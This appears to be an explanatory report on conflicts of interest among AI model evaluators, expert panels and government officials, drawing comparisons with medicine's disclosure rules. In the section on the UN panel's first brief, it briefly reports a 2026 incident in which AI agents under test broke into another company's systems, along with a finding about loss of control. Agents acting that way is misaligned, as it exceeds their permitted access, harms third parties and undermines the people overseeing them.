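AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. That is a good reason not to exclude everyone who has a friend at Anthropic, but it doesn't justify letting someone evaluate the work of their own partner or housemate, since even a team of METR's size can usually give that job to a colleague.

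### The complaint about effective altruism

Many critics are more concerned about effective altruism than about particular friendships. The movement tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and many of its members consider a catastrophe caused by AI among the world's most serious risks.

*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, describes how funding ties could compromise oversight. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority, so some of them went to work at companies such as Anthropic. The companies became extremely valuable, which made their employees rich. Those employees now give money to organisations in the same movement, including some that evaluate the companies. Evaluators can therefore come to depend on the wealth of the people they evaluate without anyone planning it.

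Critics cite the movement in making two opposite accusations. One is that evaluators who fear AI will exaggerate its dangers. Bak-Coleman dismisses that fear, calling predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". The other is that evaluators will go easy on companies where their friends and donors work. Both could be true of the same person, who might overrate the danger from AI in general and underrate the danger from the one company they trust. But the two problems need different remedies, because the first comes from a person's beliefs and the second from their ties.

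### Is a strong belief a conflict of interest?

Medical ethicists have argued for years about whether non-financial interests count as conflicts of interest. In 2016 Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review on sponsored trials, and Quinn Grundy wrote in *PLOS Biology* that having a non-financial interest is not the same as having a conflict. Every researcher has beliefs, training and personal experience, and nobody can recuse themselves from those. Bero and Grundy feared that calling them conflicts would draw attention away from money, which institutions can remove, and would make it easier to exclude people for their views. They preferred to deal with beliefs through study design and the choice of who works on the study.

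Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth took the other side in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2018, arguing that ambition, loyalty and conviction can distort judgement and harm patients just as money can, and that in practice these motives are often entangled with financial interests. They also argued that such interests shouldn't be ignored just because they are hard to manage. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also counts personal relationships, academic rivalry and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts.

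A New Zealand scandal supports part of each argument. From the 1960s, a doctor at a women's hospital in Auckland withheld standard treatment from patients with precancerous changes of the cervix because he believed that these rarely became cancer. Some of the women developed cancer, and an official inquiry in 1988 found that the hospital had failed to treat a number of patients adequately. The harm came from a belief, as Wiersma and colleagues would expect. But the doctor's colleagues already knew what he believed, so declaring it would have told them nothing new, and the patients would still have needed someone with the authority to overrule him.

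When an AI evaluator's impartiality is in doubt, a useful test is whether the concern would go away if she assessed a different company. An evaluator whose husband works at OpenAI can assess Google instead. This kind of relationship with a company calls for disclosure and usually recusal, whether or not money is involved. But an evaluator who thinks that advanced AI will probably be disastrous, or that the danger is mostly hype, will bring that opinion to every company she assesses. Recusing everyone with a firm opinion would leave evaluations to people who have thought little about the subject.

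An evaluator who has publicly called Anthropic the only responsible AI company might find it embarrassing to report that Anthropic's safeguards don't work. It would be sensible to treat that opinion like a relationship with the company and give the assessment to someone else.

General beliefs need a different approach. Evaluators can fix the threshold for a worrying result before they run the tests, so that optimists and pessimists have to read a score the same way. Companies can also bring in evaluators who disagree with one another, as the Forum's second condition recommends, but this works only if the evaluators really are different. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across several of the Forum's members, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. A company that hired both METR and Transluce might learn more by replacing one with a competent group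 that thinks the risks are overstated.

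## How are conflicts handled on expert panels that advise on AI?

Expert panels seldom test models themselves. They read the research, including what companies and third-party evaluators publish, and tell governments what they conclude from it. A biased panel could therefore mislead governments without getting any facts wrong, by giving some risks more attention than they deserve and others less.

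Three international panels advise on frontier AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular topics. The EU's scientific panel advises the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the AI Act. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

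### What the rules require

The EU has the strictest rules of the three. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 experts and barred anyone who worked for, or had a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The ban runs from the date of application to the end of the two-year term. Applicants also had to declare their jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, legal work, advisory seats and research support from the past five years, as well as current investments above a threshold. The declaration also covers relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent.

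The question about research support covers ties that the evaluators' own rules often miss. Applicants must declare support for their institution, even if none of it reached them. They must also declare support from nonprofits and non-monetary support, which would seem to include free tokens. But applicants aren't asked what the donor owns, so a grant from a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic would look the same as a grant from one with no stake.

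The Commission publishes panel members' declarations of interests. A secretariat run by the AI Office and the Commission's in-house research service manages conflicts, and the Commission can dismiss members who stop being independent. The AI Office therefore helps oversee the experts who advise it. An official who disliked a member's advice might be tempted to use a conflict of interest as a pretext for removing them, but outsiders can use the public declarations to check whether the Commission treats similar cases alike.

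The UN panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires people to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they apply and for as long as they serve. It does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it does not specify what should happen to a member who has a conflict. It bars UN employees from serving on the panel, but not employees of any other organization.

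In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments left these gaps because they could not agree on detailed rules. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. On the UN-backed climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, but the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own.

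Much less is public about how the International AI Safety Report handles conflicts. Its chair had authority over its scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. A separate advisory panel comments on the content. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* describes this panel as nominated representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

| Panel | What people declare, and to whom | Are declarations public? | Who can exclude someone? |
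|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | All conflicts of interest, to the UN, before appointment and throughout the term | The resolution does not require it | The Secretary-General picks the nominees and the General Assembly appoints them; the resolution names nobody to decide on later recusals |
| EU scientific panel | Five years of work and research support, current investments and relevant family interests, to the Commission | Yes, on a Commission website | The secretariat manages conflicts; the Commission can dismiss members |
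| International AI Safety Report | No published rule known | None known | The chair chooses the writers; governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel |

### How independent is the UN panel?

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, as Oweke points out. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU's rule would exclude all four members. The UN role is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members generally need income from elsewhere.

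Some objections have been about ties to governments. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the members, citing a potential conflict of interest because the Russian nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The bank, Sberbank, also develops AI models, so this member's job there is a tie to both a state and an AI developer.

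The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at Umeå University objected that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The researchers stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They also noticed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt these members' integrity, but argued that readers couldn't tell whether the emphasis reflected the evidence or the panel's membership without an account of how the panel chose its topics.

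Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They recommended that the AI panel publish its members' declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both.)

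The UN panel has more of a process for handling conflicts than the July report showed. In *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the legal and policy writer Peter Kahl presents the panel as a good example because the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. The UN may have managed every conflict sensibly, but outsiders cannot check this if the declarations and recusals stay confidential.

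### The Byline Times investigation

In September 2026 the panel published its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The brief found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later the British news site Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), specified in the rest of its headline that the ties were to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

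The General Assembly expected some members to have conflicts of interest, so it required all members to declare them. An acknowledgement that conflicts exist is therefore less damning than it sounds. It would be more useful to know which members had which ties, and whether any of them recused themselves from the brief on OpenAI.

The strength of such ties varies a lot. Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, has a weaker one through LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. LawZero's first donors included the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn and two funders backed by other Anthropic investors, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient had also given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. The tie is weaker because these holdings could bias the panel's brief only if Bengio worried about what the donors wanted and the donors wanted a result that suited their investments.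 That is possible, especially if a nonprofit relies on a few donors. As with the evaluators' donors, any influence might well be towards alarm.

Company salaries are a more direct tie. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Google is an investor in Anthropic. A Microsoft or Google employee who helped assess OpenAI would be judging a company in which their employer had a large commercial interest. The employee's role also matters. The panel's member from Microsoft runs a lab in Kenya that works with governments and nonprofits, which has little to do with the company's dealings with OpenAI. Even so, I would worry about these salaries more than about the donors.

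### One expert in several roles

Kahl focuses mainly on how many positions Bengio holds. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel, and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. (Bengio's last documented term as the report's chair ended in March 2026.) Two of the UK's decisions involved money for organisations that Bengio founded.

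The first was a contract with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, which the UK government gave notice in April 2025 that it would pay £720,000 without a competition. The government's first stated reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the report. As Kahl accepts, choosing Mila made practical sense, because it could hire a research and writing team that would report to Bengio. The government also prepared the conflicts assessment that procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see it, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment had taken place.

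The second was a research grant. In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the programme was funding 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero. In October a member of the Lords asked another question, about the board's role in funding decisions, its members' declarations and recusals, and the size of LawZero's award. The government answered that the board had no role in choosing grants and that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months, about 2.6% of the programme's money. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government's answer did not address declarations or recusals.

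The government's reply addresses the most obvious concern, that Bengio might have helped approve the grant, but leaves open whether the board influenced what the programme would fund. The government published the first call for proposals the same day it announced the board, so the answer depends on whether anyone consulted board members beforehand. Kahl says these are questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

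Each decision in a series could be proper while nobody checks the combined effect. For example, an expert might chair an international review which concludes that the world needs more research on a particular kind of safe AI. A government programme advised by the same expert then makes that research a priority. The expert's nonprofit applies for a grant, and an independent panel funds its proposal because it is the best one. The officials who handle the review check for ties to AI companies and find none. The programme confirms that its advisers don't choose who gets grants. The grant reviewers have no connection to the nonprofit. Everyone has followed the rules, yet one person has influenced the case for the research, its budget and the pool of projects to fund.

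The expert may also be right at every stage and be the best person for the work. A limit on how many positions someone can hold would therefore be a crude remedy, particularly in a field where governments keep asking for the same few people. Under Kahl's narrower proposal, each institution would consider an expert's other roles where they are relevant to the job it is giving them. No department would have to supervise appointments made by the UN or another country.

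Public declarations would make this much easier. The EU's form already asks for five years of positions and research support, so a complete declaration from Bengio should list most of these roles and grants. An official in London could read it in a few minutes. The UN keeps its declarations confidential, so nobody outside the UN can use them this way.

Overlapping membership creates another problem that disclosure can't fix. Kahl notes that when the UK appointed Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board as a credential, and wonders whether later appointments partly reflect earlier ones. Whatever the reason for the overlap, governments could easily overcount the evidence, because agreement between the UN panel and the report is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had led them.

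### Panels of company executives, and companies' own councils

Some panels deliberately include company executives. In March 2026 President Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, among others, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Such executives know what the industry is building and what a proposed rule would cost. But if they had to recuse themselves from everything that affects their companies, they could discuss little about AI.

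AI companies also set up their own expert councils. OpenAI created an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. Such a council can give good advice, and an outside psychologist may notice a danger that engineers have missed. But the company chooses the members and the questions, and it can end the arrangement. In 2019, Google disbanded an external AI ethics council little more than a week after announcing it, following protests over one member. A council's dependence on the company is an institutional conflict of interest, so its approval shouldn't count as outside oversight.

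### Representatives and independent experts

A *representative* sits on a panel to speak for an interest, such as a company, an industry or a government, while an *independent expert* is there to give their own judgement. If their employer changed its position, a representative would be expected to change theirs too, but an independent expert would not.

Representatives and independent experts need different rules. Representatives are invited because of their interests, so removing those interests would defeat the purpose. It helps to label the interests clearly, invite people with opposing ones and keep representatives from deciding scientific questions. On committees that advise the US drug regulator, for instance, the industry representative can speak but not vote. Independent experts should declare their interests, give up those they can and recuse themselves where necessary.

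Panel members who are appointed under the wrong category can avoid conflict-of-interest checks. In the United States, conflict-of-interest laws apply to outside experts who serve on federal committees as temporary government employees, but not to members appointed as representatives. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some departments had appointed members as representatives while relying on them for independent advice. Those members therefore avoided the checks meant for independent advisers.

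The UN panel risks the opposite mistake. All its members, including the company employees, serve "in their personal capacity", and the Secretary-General told them, in remarks published by the United Nations, that they were independent of any government, company or institution. A Google DeepMind researcher serving in a personal capacity doesn't speak for Google, but their employer still pays their salary and decides whether to promote them.

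A cleaner arrangement would give the two groups separate roles. Before the UN settled its panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that a committee of experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council could review it. The International AI Safety Report has a similar arrangement, in which government nominees advise and the chair decides. Either model could also include companies. Their staff could give evidence and point out errors, with their employers named, while people who don't work for an AI developer write the conclusions.

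## What rules bind government officials who work on AI?

American officials can go to prison for breaking conflict-of-interest rules, which seldom carry criminal penalties for company directors, evaluators and panel members. The central rule for officials is section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The same section lets whoever appoints an official exempt them from the rule, and in AI policy that power has so far mattered more than the threat of prison.

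### What section 208 forbids

An executive-branch employee commits a crime by taking part "personally and substantially" in a *particular matter* that they know affects their own finances. Taking part includes giving advice as well as making the decision. The effect on the employee's finances must be "direct and predictable", according to *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) from the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, which writes the executive branch's ethics rules. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful.

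A particular matter focuses on specific companies or people, or on a small, identifiable class of them. Testing one company's model is a particular matter, and so is writing a rule for the few companies that train frontier models. A plan for the whole economy usually isn't, because it affects too many different interests. The law may therefore not cover the broadest decisions about AI, even if they move share prices more than testing one model would.

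The law also *imputes* some others' interests to the employee, meaning it treats them as the employee's own. These are the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner in a business, an organisation where the employee also works or serves as a director, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating a job. A federal employee in the position of the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic would have had to withdraw or get a waiver.

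Small holdings are exempt, but only if the shares trade publicly. An employee can work on a matter involving specific companies while owning up to $15,000 of shares in them. For an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* also has exemptions for mutual funds, so an official whose pension is in a broad index fund can still oversee Google.

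### Recusal, sale and waiver

An employee with a larger interest can step aside from matters involving it. If that would keep them from doing the central parts of their job, the agency can order them to sell the interest. Officials who need Senate confirmation usually settle this beforehand in a public ethics agreement that lists what they will sell.

Selling investments to avoid a conflict of interest can mean a large tax bill, so Congress lets the Office of Government Ethics issue *certificates of divestiture*. An employee who gets one before selling can defer the capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. They then pay the tax when they sell those new investments.

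The third option is a written waiver, which the appointing official can grant after the employee discloses the interest, if the official decides that it is too small to be likely to compromise the employee's work. The test is looser for members of federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Expert committees on new drugs also use waivers.

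Section 207 of the same code permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as a contract or the evaluation of a particular model. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Section 207 does not stop former officials from taking a job at a company they oversaw or advising it behind the scenes.

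### A researcher joins the government's testing center

Suppose a researcher leaves a private AI company with $2 million of vested shares, meaning shares she owns outright. She takes a full-time job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. (The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).)

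| Work at the Center | While she owns the shares | Shares sold, within a year of leaving the company | Shares sold, after that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing her old company's model | No | Only if an ethics official authorises it | Yes |
| Testing a close rival's model | Not if the result would directly and predictably affect her shares | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a test standard for frontier developers | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
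| Advising on a broad plan for AI across the economy | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-year restriction in the table comes from a separate rule on impartiality, which covers former employers whether or not the employee still owns shares in them. An executive order from President Biden made political appointees wait two years, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Private shares have no open market, so she might have to wait months for the company to arrange a sale or approve a buyer. If the shares cost her $100,000, a certificate of divestiture would defer about $450,000 of federal tax on the gain, at the top rate of 23.8%. She must get the certificate before she sells.

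Selling her own shares would not be enough if her husband also had some. Section 208 would apply to her again as soon as she began discussing a return to her old company.

These rules are strict and reasonably clear, but they limit how the Center can use her expertise. It hired her partly for what she knows about one developer, and for a year or more that is the developer she is least free to examine. A large agency could give the work to somebody else, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) describes the Center as tiny.

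### Part-time officials

*Special government employees* are people the government expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could bring in experts who would not give up their careers. Section 208 applies to them, but several other rules are less strict for them. Private employers can keep paying them, even for days they spend on government work, as eight Democratic-caucus lawmakers noted in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). The one-year lobbying ban applies only to those in senior positions who served at least 60 days in their last year of service. Many file their financial disclosures confidentially.

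Part-time officials can't get certificates of divestiture, so selling investments costs them more than it costs full-time officials. This makes a waiver more attractive to everyone involved.

Elon Musk was a special government employee in early 2025 while also running xAI. The White House said he would excuse himself if a conflict of interest arose, which left him to decide whether he had one.

### The Sacks waivers

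David Sacks became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The White House gave him two conflict-of-interest waivers.

In the crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived any conflict over matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever. Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for the whole industry but not decide a case about a single company he partly owned. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which was his own. He kept stakes in private crypto companies, which made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking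 Committee (2025).

The AI waiver became public in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in the largest AI companies and data-centre operators, including xAI and Meta. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise concerns about a conflict of interest.

That figure depends on which companies count. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found from his filings that he had kept 449 investments with ties to AI, directly or through Craft. The waiver classed 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. According to the waiver, many of the software companies did not yet make material use of AI in their core business, but many probably would.

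Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the conflict-of-interest narrative was false. She said he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had determined which types of AI company he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks said on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, told the outlet that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers".

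Sacks did sell some of the holdings that mattered most for someone advising on frontier AI. A stake in xAI would have given him a direct interest in how the government treated one developer and its rivals. His hundreds of smaller stakes give him a more general interest in light regulation and fast growth, as Sam Altman's outside investments could for Altman. The Times counted the companies, not the value of the stakes, some of which may be worth very little.

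The waivers gave percentages without dollar amounts, so outsiders cannot check how much Sacks's holdings were worth. Clark told Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, that 3.8% might be a small sum for a law professor but was a lot of money for Sacks. For someone with $1 billion of investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, or 760 times the $50,000 that an ordinary employee may hold across all the companies an industry-wide rule affects. Clark also objected that the crypto waiver ignored how much the stakes might grow, which is the main reason people invest in start-ups.

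The 130-day limit proved flexible. The eight lawmakers calculated in September 2025 that Sacks would have passed it on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks left the post in March 2026, when his term ran out, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Scientific American, 12 of the 13 people Trump named to the council that month were leading technology executives.

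Sacks still has influence. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and he has since opposed AI companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown. In November, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two senior Craft executives were directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks's opposition to regulation may be sincere, and many people with no AI investments share it. The 2025 waivers covered his work as special adviser, so his new position calls for a new decision about the investments he kept.

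### The president's own shares

Section 208 doesn't apply to the president or vice president. The usual justification is that a president cannot hand constitutional duties to someone else. Presidents must disclose their trades, and Trump's latest report lists 751 transactions. According to International Business Times' *Trump's New Filing Reveals Nvidia, SpaceX And Tesla Purchases* (2026), they include purchases of Nvidia and SpaceX securities in September, the month he signed the White House Accord with the heads of Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The White House says independent managers control his investments and he did not direct the trades.

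If so, Trump could not have timed a purchase around a decision. But he can see what he owns by reading his own filing, which a blind trust would prevent, and could then favour those companies.

The American rules therefore get weaker as an official's power increases. A researcher with $2 million of shares in one developer is not allowed to help write a test standard for that developer. A part-time adviser with hundreds of AI investments could shape national policy under a waiver, and the president does not need one.

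### Britain and the European Union

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares they or their immediate family hold if their position could help them profit from those shares, and to follow the department's instructions about keeping or selling them. The code sets no fixed threshold and carries no criminal penalty of its own. A sensible manager could use that freedom to keep a researcher off one company's tests while letting her work on others, but outsiders would seldom learn about the decision.

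The department used this flexibility in 2023 when it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the Institute. The government said he had agreed to steps that included selling personal holdings in companies building the models concerned.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and the most senior officials on new jobs until the government closed it in October 2025. It could publish its disapproval but could not block an appointment. One of its last cases was Rishi Sunak, who had founded the Institute as prime minister and later took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee told him not to lobby the government for either company, and he said he would give the pay to charity. The Civil Service Commission now handles senior officials, and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards handles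 former ministers, who may have to repay their severance if they break the rules. Most of the Institute's researchers are too junior for either body, so their own department decides on their new jobs.

The EU Staff Regulations bind the staff of the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Staff may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also may not keep such an interest in a company that the Commission oversees or deals with, which seems to rule out a large stake in a frontier developer, whatever their tasks. For two years after leaving, they must tell the Commission about any new job, and the Commission can forbid it if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests.

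| | Shares | The next job | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A crime to act on matters that affect them, above small limits | Any job allowed, with limits on contacting the government | The appointing official |
| United Kingdom | Declaration, then whatever the department instructs | Conditions for up to two years | The department, or the Civil Service Commission for senior staff |
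| European Union | No interest large enough to impair independence | Notice for two years, and a possible ban | The Commission |

The EU has the firmest rule on the jobs officials take after they leave. It also has the greatest need for one, because its AI Office can help fine the companies that might hire its staff.

### Hiring from the companies

Governments recruit from AI companies because they need the same expertise as outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the government's AI work, and proposes a federally funded research centre. Such centres can pay more than the civil service, but their staff work for a contractor, so section 208 would not cover them.

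Low government pay is a large part of the problem. Most US civil servants on the general pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, and the AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier companies often offer researchers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Government jobs are therefore easiest to take for people who already own valuable shares or expect to return to industry in a few years, and both groups have the conflicts the rules are meant to control.

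The prospect of a company job could make an official either more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending its targets had, on average, won harsher outcomes, probably because this showed off their skill. The difference may lie in what future employers can see. A model tester who finds a dangerous flaw that everybody else missed shows employers how good she is, but if she quietly skips a test, the company may never learn of the favour.

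Several people have moved between the US Center and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who became its head of safety in 2024, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Section 207 allows such moves, and neither move is evidence that the official was lenient toward the companies.

A past job can also count against someone for political reasons. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center, then gave the post to Chris Fall while Burns was still starting the job. The department thanked Burns and said it had decided on someone else. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the department that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they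 are right, the department treated a former job as a sign of disloyalty, which no conflict-of-interest rule requires.

Fall resigned in July, and in November ABC News reported that the Center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News, its staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. Ethics law does little about this kind of political pressure. A tester who owns no shares and wants no company job may still hesitate to fail a model that the White House wants released.

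### Who enforces the American rules?

Each agency has ethics officials who advise its staff. The Office of Government Ethics sets standards and collects waivers, inspectors general investigate, and the Justice Department brings charges. As of August, TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, listed two prosecutions under section 208 across all agencies in fiscal 2026. The number could be low because employees follow the advice they get, because agencies deal with breaches internally, or because nobody is looking very hard for breaches.

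The president can dismiss the heads of all these bodies. Trump fired the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before Sacks received his first waiver. By May 2025 Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, was also the office's acting director. Sacks has said the office approved his waivers. The crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, says that the White House consulted the office but that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House.

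A valid waiver also prevents prosecution, because the conduct it covers is no longer a crime. As Clark told Loizos about Sacks, "No one will be able to prosecute him." The British and European systems have a similar weakness, since a department or the Commission decides most cases about its own staff. But these bodies usually rule on employees they could replace, whereas the White House ruled on an adviser the president had personally chosen.

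The remaining checks are Congress and the press. Section 208 requires the government to release waivers on request, and the Times could count Sacks's investments because the White House had to put its reasons for granting his waiver in writing. Members of Congress can ask questions, but those in the minority usually cannot compel answers. Warren first wrote to Sacks about his crypto holdings on 6 March 2025 and had not received a reply two months later.

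## What has medicine learned from disclosure, exclusion and bans?

American medicine used disclosure, recusal, waivers and divestment long before anyone oversaw frontier AI, and researchers have measured some of the results. It has also tried two tools that are rare in AI oversight: a public register in which companies report their payments, and a flat ban on consulting for industry.

### A register that the payers fill in

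Most disclosure systems rely on the person with the conflict to report it. Open Payments, a US government database, puts that duty on companies instead. Drug and device makers must report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, and they risk large fines if they don't, according to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*. Congress created the system in 2010, and data collection began in August 2013.

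Companies report research payments made under a formal research agreement; general payments, which cover everything from consulting fees to lunch; and shares that doctors or their immediate families hold in the company. For 2025 these came to $14.67 billion, according to the *Data Overview* from CMS, the federal agency that runs the register. Research accounted for $9.50 billion, general payments for $3.92 billion and ownership for $1.25 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* counts 667,898 doctors among the recipients. General payments were $3.33 billion the year before (CMS, 2025), so they rose by 18%, more than a decade after the first records became public.

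Disclosure has not stopped industry payments to doctors, but it may have changed them. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used a 2007 legal settlement that had already forced makers of hip and knee implants to publish what they paid. After the national law took effect, surgeons received a larger number of general payments, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. Research payments showed no comparable change. The study suggests that transparency may be reducing undue influence. That is possible, but the median would also fall if companies bought more meals without cutting any large fees, and small gifts can create a sense of obligation too.

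The register has helped researchers study how payments relate to prescribing. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues matched it to the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 doctors and found that those who had accepted even one meal linked to a brand-name drug prescribed more of it. The meals cost less than $20 on average. In 2021 Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing, and each had found at least one link between the two. But sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like the product. The American Medical Association stresses that payments don't necessarily imply undue influence, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* (2026).

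Patients' reactions have been less encouraging. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, which followed 1,388 American adults, linked public disclosure of industry payments to lower trust in the medical profession and in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew that their doctor had taken money. Doctors who had taken no industry money could therefore lose trust too, and a public register helps them only if patients look them up.

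### Keeping conflicted experts off drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 advisory committees, which debate and often vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug. The FDA makes the final decision. Most committee members are special government employees, so section 208 applies to them.

Members fill in a confidential form before each meeting, listing any interests that they or their close family have in its topic. Staff then recuse anyone with a conflict or, if they think the meeting needs that person, seek a waiver. The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. It publishes nothing similar when it lets in a member whose relationships only appear to be a conflict.

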